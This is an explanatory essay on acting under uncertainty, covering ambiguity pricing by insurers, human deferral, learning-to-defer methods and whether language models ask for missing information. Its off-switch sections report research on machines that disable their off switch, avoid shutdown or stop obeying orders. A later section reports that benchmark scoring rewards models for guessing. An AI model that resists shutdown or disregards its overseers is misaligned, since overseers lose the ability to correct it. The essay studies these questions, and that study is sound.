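Another cautious rule leads to the opposite choice. She could work out how much worse each option might turn out than the best one available, and pick the option for which this maximum regret is smallest. Giving the drug could lead to up to 15.6 more deaths than withholding it (if only 2% have clots), and withholding it could lead to up to 10.8 more than giving it (if 14% do), so she withholds it. A doctor or a machine instructed to "be cautious" therefore can't know what to do until someone specifies what to be cautious about.

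Averaging requires the doctor to decide how credible each study is, and she may have no grounds for doing so. The worst-case rule avoids this problem, but it can let one extreme estimate determine her decision. If ninety-nine studies pointed to 2% and a poor one to 14%, a doctor who kept them all in her range would still give the drug. She could leave out the poor study, but then she would be judging credibility, just as averaging requires.

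Sometimes she can avoid choosing between the rules. Suppose the scanner will be working again in a few hours, and 2% of the men with clots will die in the meantime. If she waits and then follows the scan, about 3 of the thousand men will die at a clot rate of 2%, 8 at 8% and 13 at 14%. That beats both other options at every probability in the range, so waiting is the best choice under every rule.

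Waiting helps here because the drug can cause harm that stopping it won't undo. If a bleed were as easy to reverse as an infusion is to stop, she could treat him now and correct any mistake later. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". This benefit comes from what she could learn in the meantime, so waiting has no option value when there is nothing more to learn.

Irreversibility alone isn't enough reason to wait, because a death from an untreated clot is just as permanent. If more than about one in ten of the men with clots would die before the scan, giving the drug at once would be better at 14% but still worse at 2%, and the doctor would again have to choose a rule. She can sometimes do better with a step that is easier to reverse, such as a drug that wears off quickly. The agent that moves an old folder to an archive for a month does the same, using a little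 disk space so that the decision can still be changed.

### Do insurers overcharge for ambiguity?

Insurers' reactions to ambiguity are easier to measure than doctors' because insurers have to put a price on it. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) asked professional actuaries and others with economic training to price insurance policies in the roles of customers and insurance firms. When losses were unlikely, both customers and firms priced insurance higher if the probability was ambiguous, and firms reacted more strongly. This aversion to ambiguity faded as losses became more likely, and customers preferred ambiguity when a loss was highly probable.

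In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 American insurers, about two-thirds of them actuaries, to imagine covering 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire. Damage to a home would cost the company $100,000. Two modelling firms had estimated the yearly probability of damage. Each insurer saw three cases and gave the lowest premium they would charge, excluding administrative costs.

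| What the two firms report | Expected loss per home, from a plain average | Median premium | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,281 |
| Both say 0.5% to 2% | $1,250 | $1,500 | $1,596 |
| One says 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,250 | $1,925 | $1,668 |

The average premiums (geometric means, which reduce the influence of extreme answers) were 25% higher when the firms agreed on a range and 30% higher when they disagreed. Cabantous and colleagues conclude that insurers dislike ambiguity, but the whole increase for an agreed range could come from how insurers average the two ends of the range. The researchers chose the range so that its geometric mean was 1%, but an insurer who takes the plain average of 0.5% and 2% gets 1.25%, which raises the expected loss by 25%. They also compare the premiums with the expected loss based on the plain average, but they put that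 loss at $1,125 instead of $1,250, which makes the insurers look more averse to ambiguity than they were.

The medians are better evidence. The median insurer charged exactly the expected loss when the firms agreed on 1%, well above it when they agreed on a range, and close to the worst case of $2,000 when they disagreed. Just over half of insurers charged more in both ambiguous cases than in the case with known odds. The survey was limited, though, because no money was at stake, trade associations had advertised it to their members, and more than three-quarters of participants had spent five years or less in their jobs.

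Disagreement between the firms did not raise premiums significantly more than an agreed range did. For fires, it even lowered them, although insurers took disagreement as a sign of incompetence. All 26 insurers who saw the firms agree on the probability of a fire thought them competent, compared with 60% when the firms disagreed. For hurricanes, disagreement made little difference to how competent the firms seemed, perhaps because insurers are used to conflicting models.

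Economists' standard model treats charging extra for ambiguity as an error. *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* explains that the model assumes an insurer is neutral towards risk and maximises expected profit, so only the average loss should matter. An insurer who charges extra loses business to a competitor who goes by the average. The article also says ambiguity was partly responsible for the collapse of private insurance against pollution and for government involvement in covering floods and nuclear accidents.

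Insurers can reasonably reply that an error in the probability affects every policy at once. Suppose 1,000 homes each have a known 1% chance of a fire, and the fires are independent. The company can expect about ten claims and will rarely get 20. If the true probability could be either 0.5% or 2%, it can expect either five claims or 20, and selling more policies doesn't help because each new policy has the same unknown probability. At a premium of $1,250 per home, the company would expect to lose $750,000 if the probability is 2%, so if it could go bankrupt, it has good reason to charge extra for this uncertainty.

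This justifies the surcharge but not the worst-case rule, since an insurer who averages the probabilities but fears bankruptcy would also charge more. It gives less support to a doctor who treats one patient and cannot be ruined by a wrong probability. But a company that supplies the same AI model to a thousand hospitals is in a position like the insurer's. If the model underestimates the chance of an embolism for some kind of patient, it will do so in every hospital, whereas a thousand doctors' mistakes would partly cancel out unless they had all learned them from the same source.

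### When the doubt is about what someone wants

The doctor can scan for a clot, but an agent that is unsure what its user wants can often learn this only from the user. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine does better by letting a person decide. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure how much she values a particular act. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch. Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing her, including disabling the switch.

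An agent finds an old folder and estimates a 60% chance that the user wants it deleted. Deleting it is worth +10 if the user wants that and −10 if not, while leaving it alone is worth 0.

- If the agent deletes the folder at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it asks and the user always answers correctly, it deletes the folder only when that is worth +10, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

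The user's answer is worth the difference, 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the argument exactly analogous to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. They prove that letting a perfectly rational person decide is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act might be either good or bad for her, even if the robot is almost certain that the act is good.

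People make mistakes, however. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right, the value of asking becomes

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

If the user errs 20% of the time, asking is worth 4, still twice as much as acting. At 40%, asking is worth 2, the same as acting, and above that the agent does better by ignoring the user. Whenever the gain and the loss are the same size, asking beats acting if the user is less likely to be wrong than the agent. So an agent that is 95% sure should ask only a user who errs less than 5% of the time.

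Unequal stakes change this a great deal. If the folder might hold the only copy of the accounts, a wrong deletion could be worth −100. An agent that is 95% sure deletion is right should then ask the user first, unless the user is wrong more than about a third of the time. This is the same action threshold as before, with the user replacing the scan.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a person errs more often when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the value of the act follows a bell curve, its incentive to let her decide is

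σ² × s − |μ| × c

where σ² is the variance of the belief and |μ| is the size of the act's expected value. The responsiveness, s, is how fast the probability that she allows the act rises with its true value, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot could expect to lose if something random, such as lightning, triggered the switch. The first term grows with the robot's doubt and with the quality of her judgement. For a toddler alone in a self-driving car, s is close to zero while the car has little doubt about what to do, so the calculation tells the car to keep the off switch away from the child.

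In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its doubt matched the evidence, so a designer can't solve the problem by making a machine as doubtful as possible. Extra doubt made the robot defer more readily but choose worse proposals, and the loss was greater when it had more options.

### Why a machine might stop deferring

The agent uses its own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, which may be too low. Suppose it is 95% sure but right only 70% of the time, and the user errs 10% of the time. If a right action gains 10 and a wrong one loses 10, the agent calculates that acting alone is worth 9 and asking is worth 8.5, so it acts. At its true success rate, acting is worth 4 and asking is worth 6. An overconfident machine fails to ask when it needs to, like the internists who asked for few consultations on hard cases. *The AI off-switch problem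 as a signalling game* (2025) proves the extreme case, that a machine with no uncertainty will disable its off-switch when the person is not fully rational.

Learning can make this worse. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives an order at each step and treats it as evidence of what the person wants. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model of her is correct, acting on its best estimate of what she wants serves her better on average than always obeying. As the robot learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

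She may want that from a robot with a correct model of her. Milli and colleagues then removed some of the things the person cared about from the robot's model. Suppose an agent knows the age and size of each folder but has no concept of a legal duty to keep records. When the user tells it to keep an enormous folder from ten years ago, it can explain the order only as a mistake. More such orders won't teach it about the law, but they may make it more certain of its wrong conclusions. In the simulations, robots with such gaps obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders.

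In 2018 Ryan Carey extended this objection to cover shutdown commands. He showed that a machine can lose its incentive to obey them if programmers make a mistake in describing the possible rewards. He argued that the off switch should depend on something smaller and easier to check than the machine's whole model of human values.

Milli and colleagues found that including too many features in the robot's model is much safer than including too few, because irrelevant features made the robot more obedient and it still outperformed blind obedience. The robot can also obey every order during a trial period while it tests its model. For each order, it guesses the person's preferences from that order alone, then checks whether the order is the best choice given those preferences. If this check often fails, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. In their simulation,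 a trial of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others. With such a trial, the agent in the example could have noticed that it could not make sense of the user's orders, much as the fire commander noticed smoke where he expected none. The check can't detect a gap in the model that none of the trial orders exposes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other ways of learning what the person wants might disable the switch, find out for itself and decide alone. If the agent could learn the user's wishes perfectly from his old emails, it would get the full value of 6, compared with 5 if it asked a user who errs 10% of the time.

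Even a perfectly rational user may lack facts that the agent has. Suppose the agent has checked that a second copy of the accounts exists, but the user doesn't know this and would refuse the deletion. Deferring then yields nothing, while acting yields 10. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent acting in a rational person's interests will sometimes avoid shutdown for this kind of reason. The obvious remedy is for the agent to tell the user about the copy. In the paper's model, more communication never lowers the expected result, but when communication is limited, adding more can make the agent defer less often.

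These objections all arise because the machine defers only when its own calculation favours deferring. A designer could instead make deferring a habit that doesn't depend on the calculation. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint on human override, describes Paul Christiano's suggestion that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could produce a lasting disposition to accept correction. A designer could also impose a fixed rule, such as always asking before deleting anything.

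In the example with equal stakes, such a rule lowers the score of an agent that really is right 95% of the time from 9 to 8.5, because the user it asks errs 10% of the time. It raises the overconfident agent's score from 4 to 6. If the designer can't tell the two apart, the rule improves the average score as long as more than one agent in five is overconfident to this degree. But if each question also takes up user time worth one point, more than three in five would have to be overconfident. A fixed rule therefore suits rare and serious acts better than hundreds of small ones.

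## How does a machine learn which cases to hand to a person?

An agent that must ask before every deletion asks just as often when it is sure as when it is guessing. A machine can instead pick out the cases it should not settle alone. The oldest rule for this comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who in 1957 was working on machines that read printed characters. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs d. If the machine's best answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the machine should answer only if

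p ≥ 1 − d

If the penalty for leaving a blank is a fifth of the penalty for a wrong answer, a machine should answer "B" when it calculates an 85% chance that a letter is a B, and leave a blank when it calculates 75%. No rule does better than this one if the probabilities are accurate and the penalty for a blank is always the same.

When a person takes over the cases a model abstains on, the penalty for abstaining, d, is no longer the same for every case. It has to include her mistakes as well as her time, and she makes more mistakes on some cases than on others. If a patient moves during a scan, the blurred image is hard for the model and may be just as hard for the radiologist. Chow's rule still refers that scan to her, because it uses only the model's confidence.

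Learning to defer replaces the fixed cost with an estimate of how well the person would do on this particular case. If h is the probability that she is right and c is the cost of asking her, the machine should hand over when

h − c > p

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the rule without the cost. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) allows for a cost but notes that most research sets it to zero.

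Suppose a radiologist is right about 85% of scans, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and asking her adds a penalty of 0.05. Handing her a scan then carries an average penalty of 0.20, so a designer using Chow's rule would have the model answer whenever it was at least 80% sure. The two rules disagree about both of these scans.

| | Blurred scan | Clear scan with an unusual implant |
|---|---|---|
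| Model's chance of being right | 70% | 85% |
| Radiologist's chance of being right | 60% | 98% |
| Chow's rule | Hand over | Answer |
| Learning to defer | Answer | Hand over |
| Expected cost if the model answers | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Expected cost if the radiologist does | 0.45 | 0.07 |

Chow's rule assigns both scans to the wrong reader. It sends the radiologist one that she reads less accurately than the model does, and leaves the model one that she would almost certainly have read correctly. Neither reader is a good choice for the blurred scan. Repeating it might be better, but learning to defer only compares the model with the radiologist.

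### Training the model and the rule together

The machine has to use the radiologist's record to estimate her chance of being right about a new scan. For each training case it needs the scan, the true diagnosis and her diagnosis.

Madras and colleagues (2018) trained the model and the hand-over rule together. In the form that Pugnana and colleagues give, the quantity to minimise for each case is

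(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss

where s says whether the case goes to the person, and each loss measures how far an answer is from the truth. A case that goes to the person no longer counts against the model, so training can concentrate the model's effort on the cases it will keep. The drawback is that such a model may be poor at the cases it usually hands over, which matters on a night when nobody is there to take them.

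If some combination of model and rule makes no mistakes, minimising this quantity will find it, given enough data. Real tasks rarely allow perfect accuracy, and Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) say in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* that the early method lacked a more general guarantee.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) supplied one by treating "hand over" as an extra answer. The model divides 100% among the possible diagnoses and "hand over", then picks whichever gets the largest share. Its loss on a training case is

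−log(share of the true diagnosis) − log(share of "hand over")

with the second term included only if the person got that case right. Training therefore always pushes up the share of the true diagnosis, and pushes up "hand over" on the kinds of case the person gets right.

With enough data, each option's share becomes proportional to its chance of being right. Suppose scans of a certain kind show a clot 70% of the time, and the radiologist reads 90% of them correctly. The chances are then 0.7 for "clot", 0.3 for "no clot" and 0.9 for "hand over". They add up to 1.9, so the loss is lowest when the shares are 37%, 16% and 47%. "Hand over" gets the largest share exactly when the radiologist is more likely to be right than the model's best answer, as the rule requires.

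The shares also give the model's estimate of how often she is right, because dividing the 47% for "hand over" by the remaining 53% gives back her 90%. But an imperfectly trained model can give "hand over" a share of 60%, which would imply that she is right 150% of the time. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) changed the loss so that the model's estimates of the person's accuracy stay sensible.

### CoDoC, and what happens when the images change

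CoDoC, an early medical example that Dvijotham and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, learns when to defer to clinicians without changing the existing diagnostic model. It compares the model's scores and the clinicians' opinions with the true diagnoses in past cases, and learns for which scores the clinicians were more accurate than the model. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, describe this as tuning a range of confidence within which the model should defer.

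The researchers tested CoDoC on records from breast cancer screening in the UK, where two readers examine each mammogram and a further opinion settles disagreements. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms without missing more cancers, and it cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models tested.

CoDoC needs little data because its only input is the model's score, so it also treats a blurred scan and an implant scan alike if the model gives them the same score. The clinicians had also read these cases in their ordinary work. In a live system, they would know that the machine had passed them a case, and a larger share of their cases would be difficult, so only trials in working clinics can show whether the gains last.

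Later researchers have asked whether a threshold on the model's confidence might be safer than a trained deferral rule when conditions change. Wundram and Baumgartner tested this on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that can cause blindness. They compared two trained deferral methods with five that set a threshold on a measure of the model's uncertainty. If a method hands over the right images, the model's accuracy on the rest should rise.

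The two trained methods' accuracy rose only until one had handed over about 15% of the images and the other about 40%, and then it fell. One of them mostly handed over images that showed glaucoma. There was some reason for this, because that model missed 56% of the glaucoma cases when it worked alone, but its falling accuracy shows that it was also handing over images it would have classified correctly. Three of the threshold methods became more accurate as they handed over more images, as expected, and one got steadily worse.

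When the researchers added noise to the images, one trained method handed over mostly images that had been classified correctly, and only two of the threshold methods still worked properly. One of those two gave uncertainty estimates so small that a hospital would struggle to set a threshold. None of the models classified glaucoma acceptably on photographs from a camera not used in training, so there was no point in testing which of those images they handed over.

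The study included no doctors, so it is limited as a test of learning to defer. Both trained methods learned when to give up a case for a fixed penalty, which is Chow's problem. They had no answers from a person to learn from, so they could not use the one advantage that learning to defer has over a threshold.

A machine might also use different rules in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues propose switching between deferral policies according to the model's epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more knowledge could remove. They report that this beat the leading alternatives in fraud detection. Like the fire commander's change of plan, this approach depends on noticing when conditions are unfamiliar.

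### Tired experts and long queues

A person's accuracy may vary during the day, which her average record doesn't show. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. The share of healthy women whom they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. If a model is right about 78% of such scans, it should hand them over in the early morning and keep them in the late morning, but a rule based only on the radiologists' average accuracy would make the same choice at both times.

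Mou and colleagues designed a hand-over rule that takes into account how far the person has got through a sequence of cases and whether her last checked answer was right. They tested it on pictures of ten kinds of object, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Compared with an ordinary rule, it raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7%, and from 93.9% to 94.8%. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, but with only 200 answers from each annotator, the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

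Nearly all of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Removing feedback on the person's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. On an ordinary day, a hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from knowing how long a radiologist has been at work. Feedback helped more when the simulated expert suddenly got worse, but it still added no more than about 0.6 points.

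The method also did better than an ordinary rule on chest X-rays. But Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the radiologists' decline to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the result shows that the method can follow a decline, but not how much a real hospital would gain. They also point out that a system that rarely hands anything over cannot detect when the person has recovered. It would have to send her a case now and then to check.

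In these experiments, the expert tires at the same rate whatever the machine does. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models her accuracy as depending on the work she has already received. Handing her an easy case then leaves her more tired, and so less accurate, when a hard one arrives.

Cases handed to a person can also pile up. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out what a machine should do when every case it hands over joins a queue. In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for asking an expert, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The experts finish a case in 35% of rounds and are always right. If they could answer immediately, the machine should hand over any case it had less than a 75% chance of getting right, as in Chow's rule.

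With four cases already in the queue, a new one waits about 13 rounds, which adds 0.40 to the cost and lowers the threshold to 35%. The table applies their costs to the last case of the day.

| Cases already waiting | Hand over if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |
| 8 (queue full) | Never |

The thresholds are lower when more cases are to come, because each case in the queue delays the ones behind it. This is sensible for questions of equal importance, but in a hospital it would mean that a model with a 60% chance of being right decides a patient's diagnosis because the doctors are busy. A designer can prevent this by setting a higher penalty for errors that could kill someone, but the hospital then needs enough doctors to take the cases.

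The machine must also learn how reliable the model is, but it gets feedback only on the cases it hands over. Suppose the model gives several answers with 90% confidence, and the first three that an expert checks are right. If the machine estimated reliability from those three alone, it would treat all such answers as right, stop handing them over, and get no more evidence to correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the model is about as unreliable as the evidence allows, so the machine keeps handing over such cases until it has enough evidence.

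They tried this with two small language models, measuring confidence by how many of 20 attempts at a question gave the same answer. On medical questions, when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Measured against an ideal policy, a system that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right lost 20 to 65 times as much as the best system that learned from the experts. On mathematics questions, agreement was a better guide and trusting it did little harm. Someone would have to check some answers to know whether agreement could be trusted for a given set of questions.

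### Learning about an expert from a few answers

Training a deferral rule can take more answers than a busy doctor will provide. In comparisons by Bary and colleagues, the trained methods used 8,000 answers from each expert for images of skin lesions and 50,000 for pictures of everyday objects.

Their alternative needs no training beyond the original model's. It uses conformal prediction, which turns the model's output into a set of possible answers. The designer uses cases with known answers to check how low the model sometimes rates the correct one, then makes the sets large enough to include the correct answer in, say, 95% of cases. If the set for a new image contains one answer, the machine gives it. If the set contains two or more, the machine looks for the expert who is best at telling those answers apart.

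Suppose the model has narrowed a lesion down to a melanoma or a harmless mole. One dermatologist diagnoses 80% of all lesions correctly, but only 60% when the choice is between these two. Another is right 70% of the time overall but 90% of the time on this choice, so the second dermatologist should get the case.

On the skin lesions, this method used 840 answers from each of nine simulated experts. Its accuracy was between 89.6% and 90.8%, depending on the model, compared with 89.2% to 90.2% for the best trained method. But it handed over 32% to 39% of the images, while the trained method handed over only 7% to 15%. Bary and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra training that the other method gave its classifier. The nine experts together give about 64,000 fewer answers at the start, then roughly one extra answer for every four images, so this method would need fewer answers in total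 until it had processed about 260,000 images. A small clinic might never see that many images, but a national screening programme could within months.

On the pictures of everyday objects, the trained methods handed every picture to a person. The best annotator was right 99% of the time and the models about 92%, so without a penalty for asking, there was little reason to leave any picture to a model.

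Bary and colleagues say their method can match trained methods with up to 91.3% fewer answers per expert. That figure compares it with the version of the rival method that needed more data. Against the version that needed less, the same calculation gives about 87%. A trained rule might learn that an expert has trouble with melanomas on dark skin, but their method cannot, because it assumes she is equally good at all melanomas.

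*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) estimates a newcomer's strengths from a few dozen answers by comparing them with people the system already has data on. The researchers used ten simulated experts, each of whom always recognised eight of ten kinds of object and always got the other two wrong. With 100 answers from each expert, the system's accuracy reached about 89%, compared with 76.3% for the model alone. Real people are less consistent, and the researchers warn that inconsistent answers in the first small sample can badly hurt the system's performance.

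When the simulated experts recognised only two kinds of object, all four versions of the system did worse than the model alone, by 0.9 to 12.3 percentage points. The loss came from misjudging the experts. A perfect hand-over rule would never do worse than the model, since it could always keep every case. Anyone who installs such a system should check that it does better than the model alone, as well as the people alone.

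### Combining knowledge instead of choosing

All of these methods choose between the model's answer and a person's, which wastes information if each has some that the other lacks. Pugnana and colleagues show how much this can waste with a two-feature example. Suppose two facts are enough to tell apart four equally common illnesses.

| | No recent operation | Recent operation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal oxygen level | Illness A | Illness B |
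| Low oxygen level | Illness C | Illness D |

The model receives only the oxygen level, from a sensor. The doctor knows only about the operation, from talking to the patient. When the oxygen is low, the model can narrow the illness down to C or D but can't distinguish between them, so it is right half the time. The doctor is also right half the time. No rule for choosing between their answers can do better than 50%, because both answers are guesses. But if the doctor enters the operation into the model, the model is right every time.

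The 50% limit depends on the doctor guessing at random. If she always assumed a normal oxygen level when she didn't know, the machine could learn to hand over every patient whose level was normal, and she would be right about all of them. The machine would still have to guess for the rest, so overall accuracy would be 75%. Learning to defer can exploit a person's habits, but here it is less accurate than pooling the two facts.

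Pugnana and colleagues therefore train one model that works alone and another that also uses what a person knows. The machine asks the person when her input should reduce its expected error by enough, which is another use of the value of information. If she has time for one case in ten, it asks about those where her input should help most. In their experiments, this method beat learning to defer when the experts supplied more than a diagnosis.

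This is clarification rather than deferral, because the machine still makes the decision. It works well when the doctor knows a fact that the model lacks, but less well if the model is likely to misuse that fact. A doctor who has only answered a question about an operation may never see the resulting diagnosis, so she couldn't correct it. The hospital could also have her approve the diagnosis after the machine combines the information, though that would take more of her time.

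A combined system also has to adapt when people change how they work. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes one that uses a person's judgement and a model's to produce a set of possible answers, and adjusts its method after each case. When the researchers changed the person's strategy or the amount of noise partway through, the sets still contained the correct answer about as often as intended. A version with fixed settings drifted away from the intended rate and did not recover.

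### Sorting cases by the reason for doubt

Two cases can leave a model equally unsure but need different treatment. Israeli officers responded to some kinds of doubt by searching for facts and to others by weighing their options, and a machine could sort its cases in a similar way. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLM Performance Predictors* for content moderation, which means deciding whether posts and videos break a platform's rules. The researchers are from Zefr, a company in Los Angeles, and the Technion and Reichman University in Israel.

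Bachar and colleagues had language models choose among four answers: the item breaks the rule, it does not, the evidence is inconclusive, or the rule is inconclusive. A video with no transcript might lack evidence. A post that falls between two definitions of hate speech exposes a gap in the policy, even if the post itself is clear. They propose sending cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers, and using cases where the rule is inconclusive to rewrite the policy or retrain the model.

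A second, much simpler model then estimates how likely the language model's answer is to be right. It uses the probabilities behind the answer, the language model's stated confidence and the two flags for inconclusive cases. If the estimate is too low, a person reviews the item. The researchers did not use step-by-step reasoning for their main results, because it made the language models more confident without making them better calibrated.

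They report large savings, but their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. It leaves the error out of the missed ones, then subtracts its cost again. By this formula, the cost with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on a set of text posts was $38, compared with $132 for the best simple threshold on the model's probabilities and $127 for trusting every answer.

Their accuracy scores are enough to redo the calculation. GPT-4o mini got 150 of the test's roughly 900 items wrong. A review costs 0.64 times as much as a missed error.

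| | Items sent to a person | Errors caught | Errors missed | Total cost, in missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every answer | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Best simple threshold | 331 | 117 | 33 | 245 |
| Bachar and colleagues' system | 148 | 105 | 45 | 140 |

The system is still far better than the simple threshold, because it catches nearly as many errors with less than half the reviews. But it costs only about 7% less than never asking anyone, not the 70% less that the published costs imply. At this cost per review, reviews lower the total cost only if more than 64% of the items sent for review are mistakes. The share was 71% in Bachar's system and only 35% with the simple threshold. On a harder set of videos in 12 languages, using the system with two of the nine language models cost more than trusting every answer, even under the generous formula.

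Removing the two flags raised the costs, most clearly for two of Google's Gemini models, so the flags seem to help predict mistakes. But Bachar and colleagues do not report results from sending the two kinds of case to different people, so the separate routes remain a proposal. The flags appear in fewer than 5% of cases.

Their plan for unclear policy makes sense, because a reviewer who settles one borderline post leaves the next moderator with the same problem. Their plan for missing evidence is weaker. A senior reviewer may be better at interpreting a blurry frame, but she knows no more than the model about what was said in a video with no transcript. The machine should first try to get the transcript, and call the reviewer if it can't.

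## Do language models notice that information is missing, and do they ask?

A moderator with no transcript can see that something is missing, but a language model working for an ordinary user has to notice the gap on its own and then decide whether to ask, assume or stop.

Developers have written rules for when a model should ask. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, tells its model Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when a request is genuinely unclear. Claude should also look for ways to keep working on long tasks, such as making choices that are easy to see and undo, because waiting for a reply can cause delays. But it should take special care just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, models should weigh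 how bad a wrong assumption would be against the trouble of asking. Often they should answer and state what they assumed, but an agent should check with the user before taking a step with serious side effects that are hard to reverse.

Both developers recommend that a model ask when a mistake would do serious harm and the user probably knows the answer, which roughly matches the result of the calculation for the agent and the old folder. A model can fall short of this in three ways. The agent told to clear out the old files may not notice that "old" could mean several things. It may notice, but guess that the user means files over a year old and delete them. Or it may ask badly, for example by requesting approval for every folder or by asking only after it has deleted half of them.

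### Why guessing can pay

Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way developers score tests rewards guessing. Suppose a test asks for a stranger's birthday and gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A model that picks a date at random will earn the point about once in 365 tries, while a model that admits it doesn't know will never earn it. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

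They propose taking points away for mistakes and telling the model how many. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence level that the test's designer chooses. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering pays only when p is above t. If t is 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% sure can expect to lose 0.2. This is Chow's rule for the character-reading machine in another form.

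When OpenAI announced the paper, it compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table also shows what they would have scored with penalties.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score if a mistake costs 1 point (t = 50%) | −51 | −4 |
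| Score if a mistake costs 3 points (t = 75%) | −201 | −56 |

The model that makes nearly three times as many mistakes scores higher under ordinary marking. The penalised scores are a little unfair to both models, since neither was told about a penalty and either might have declined to answer more often if it had been.

A penalty encourages a model to act on its confidence, but it doesn't make that confidence accurate. A model that assigns 90% confidence to its answers but is right only 60% of the time will answer when t is 75%, and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Training with the penalty might correct this, but testing with it only exposes the problem. The penalized score also shows only whether the model's confidence was above or below t, while the Brier score can distinguish an answer held at 76% from one held at 99%.

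The right threshold also varies with the use. The doctor should treat the breathless man at a 10% chance of a clot, but a lawyer would want to be almost certain that a case exists before citing it. Kalai and colleagues print the threshold, t, in the test's instructions. That makes the test fair, but few users will state a threshold, so in ordinary use the model has to infer one from what is at stake.

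The scheme has a further problem for agents, because it treats "I don't know" as a final answer. If the user has the missing information, the best response is to ask for it. Some tests of agents give a sensible question zero points, the same score as giving up.

### Gaps that agents do not notice

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested research agents, which search for documents, read them and write a long report with references. To learn what people omit from their questions, they had three junior researchers use one agent for their own work for two weeks, rewording each question until they were satisfied with the report. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the original. Most often this was a limit on the scope, such as a period or a group of patients (45%), followed by a precise technical term (37%) and a preference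 about the answer (33%).

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and scored each report by how well it answered the complete question. The table shows the results on one benchmark, ResearchQA, when all three kinds were missing.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing | Score with the complete question | Score with the stripped question |
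|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18% | 8% | 74% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 13% | 87% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1% | 6% | 93% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

The scores fell by more than half, but the references were about as good as before. For GPT-5.4, about 70% of the cited documents supported the claims they were attached to, whether or not the question was complete, so a reader who checked the references would not learn that the report had answered a different question. One complete question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood from their lungs.

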